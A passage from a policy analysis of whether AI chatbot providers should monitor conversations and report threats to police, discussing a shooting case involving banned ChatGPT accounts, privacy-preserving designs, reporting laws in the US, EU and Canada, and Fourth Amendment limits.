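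OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the account it banned in June 2025. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the minister asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI could reconsider only the messages it still had.

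British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The RCMP, which can legally demand such records, said every company had complied with its requests.

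Very few of the alternatives to a central store would have given OpenAI anything to debate.

| Mechanism | What OpenAI would have learned about the first account |
|---|---|
| On-device classifier that only warns its owner | Nothing |
| Local DP at ε = 1 | At most a yes, which almost 27% of harmless users' phones would also send |
| Secure aggregation | At most one more flag in a total |
| Sealed analysis of uploads | At most one more conversation in a noisy count |
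| Private search for new harms | Nothing, since a label needs about 19 users |
| Chatbot in sealed hardware | Nothing, although a filter could have refused and suggested a helpline |
| Customer-held logs with alerts to OpenAI | A category and a severity, with the text in the shooter's own storage |
| Threshold decryption | The flagged conversations, if there were enough of them |
| Message franking | Nothing before the attack; afterwards, proof that a saved transcript was genuine |
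| Revocable anonymous credential | Only what the provider could see in the session, without a name |
| Central store | The conversations, linked to an account |

OpenAI already had investigative access in June 2025, although the case is often used to argue for such access. Its reviewers read the conversations, and the company decided not to contact the police. A lower threshold for reporting might have been enough to change that decision, whereas a system without readable text would have removed the chance to report.

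The second account is evidence of a different failure, because OpenAI had a central store and still didn't recognise a banned user in time. A revocable credential might have worked better if each person could get only one. That would require an identity check, and a banned user could still go to another company. De Mello Barreto argues for shared incident reports partly because of that kind of move between providers.

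A lower threshold also produces more mistaken reports. Suppose that 10 of the 100 million users will attack someone after discussing it with the chatbot. If classifiers and reviewers together identify nine of them and wrongly pick one in 100,000 of the other users, the police will receive about 1,009 reports, of which nine are right. The police may consider the visits worthwhile, since a visit does far less harm than a massacre, but about 1,000 people would have to explain to an officer a short story, a joke or something they wrote on a very bad night.

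### What providers have to report

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they become aware of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the duty to child sex trafficking and enticement, and requires providers to preserve the contents of their reports for a year.

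A provider that can't see any content will usually have nothing to report. De Mello Barreto contrasts Facebook's public feeds, where Meta finds and reports abuse images, with encrypted WhatsApp chats, which it can't search. He warns that a duty to report without a duty to search may encourage companies not to look. OpenAI, however, still scans images under zero data retention (ZDR), and its *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for earlier detection and faster reports.

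For threats of violence, US privacy law allows a provider to tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto notes that AI companies have no clear obligation to tell the police.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting by developers of the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. From 1 January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These laws mainly cover catastrophes, which California and New York define as more than 50 people killed or seriously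 injured, or over $1 billion in damage. They also cover some smaller incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. A case in which a user discusses a shooting with a chatbot and then kills eight people doesn't obviously fit either category.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a single death can qualify if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets a ten-day limit for a first report about a death.

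Harm triggers these duties, so a provider still has them if it makes conversations unreadable. But it may never find out that its model played a part in the harm. If the police inform the provider, it may have little to add beyond the date and the name of the model.

Outsiders may not see the reports either. New York exempts them from its public records law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that California's reports may not be accessible to the public.

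Canada is considering rules aimed more directly at cases like Tumbler Ridge. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June, would have a new commission issue guidelines on when large chatbot services should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill doesn't require the danger to be imminent, so the threshold could be much lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025. Shortly after the attack, the legal scholar Emily Laidlaw predicted that a legal standard probably wouldn't "differ very much" from OpenAI's policy, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026).

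The bill explicitly doesn't require operators to search proactively for harmful content. But if a user expresses an intention to kill someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. A filter in sealed hardware could do this without telling the provider anything. The operator would also have to disclose any criteria it uses for contacting the police and how often it has contacted them. A provider that couldn't read conversations could presumably report zero contacts and still comply.

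### When a company searches for the government

A law requiring AI companies to search conversations would face a Fourth Amendment obstacle in the United States. The amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not against searches by a company acting on its own. Courts have upheld the duty to report child abuse material on this basis. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because providers remain free not to search.

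If the government required a provider to search user conversations, a defendant could argue that the provider had acted as a government agent and needed a warrant. A court that agreed could exclude the evidence, making it harder to convict some of the people the requirement was meant to hold to account.

It can also matter whether a person at the company has read the content. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without anyone there opening the files. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, and the same appeals court ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Fully automated monitoring protects privacy better inside the company, but its alerts may give police only enough grounds to ask for a warrant.

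De Mello Barreto considers another model, which requires companies to keep records rather than search them. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, taking into account that the government still needed legal process to get the records and that the law targeted particular kinds of transactions. Later decisions held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, and by that reasoning chat logs would have no more protection than bank records.

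Courts have since moved away from applying this rule to all digital data. A federal appeals court gave stored emails more protection in 2010, and the Supreme Court did the same for phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The Supreme Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether people could avoid producing them. Chat logs are at least as revealing as location records, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The third factor is the weakest argument for protecting chat logs, because people choose what to type, although that may change as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

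De Mello Barreto concludes that a blanket monitoring requirement could be unconstitutional, but that a narrow one might survive. It could limit monitoring to predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, forbid the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, require deletion after a set period and stop police from using the results for lesser crimes. Sealed hardware could enforce some of these limits, including the ban on bulk transfer. Courts would still have to enforce the limit on police use, because hardware cannot control what an investigator does with a transcript.

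### The dispute over access

Rare, severe harm is a strong argument for letting providers investigate. Differential privacy protects someone planning a murder as much as anyone else, and a filter that blocks the answer leaves that person free to carry on elsewhere. Investigators can also correct automated systems' mistakes. Even Anthropic, which built Clio to report only aggregates, makes an exception for safety work.

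Opponents doubt that such a power will stay narrow. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that a duty to report what people tell a chatbot would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor private conversations on a large scale, and would take effect only when harm was already imminent. It wants regulators to focus on chatbot design instead.

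Another concern is that police could get private conversations without asking a judge. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will treat the Canadian bill's disclosure rules as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), notes that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. That test is harder to apply when a company volunteers chats under guidelines that don't formally require disclosure.

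The Tumbler Ridge case supports the prediction that access will widen. Within nine months of the ban, OpenAI had loosened its criteria and a minister had asked it to apply a new standard to a year of old messages. Many people would consider both sensible, and rechecking the messages might identify someone dangerous. But users wrote those messages under the earlier policy, and a government might next ask about protest plans or abortions.

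This is a better argument against open-ended archives than against all investigation. A provider could keep only flagged conversations, for a short time, and publish any new condition before it takes effect. Threshold decryption or sealed hardware could make it hard to apply that condition to older records. Staff would still have some readable evidence under these limits, but they could not do some useful repeat reviews, including part of the review that the Canadian minister requested.

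Geist's own, more modest proposal is that companies publish their criteria for contacting the police and annual totals of what they disclose. This would cost little and wouldn't require changing the monitoring system. Bill C-34 adopts much of the proposal, but the public version of each company's safety plan must leave out the circumstances in which the company notified the police, so Canadians would learn how many people it had reported without learning whether it had good reason to report them.
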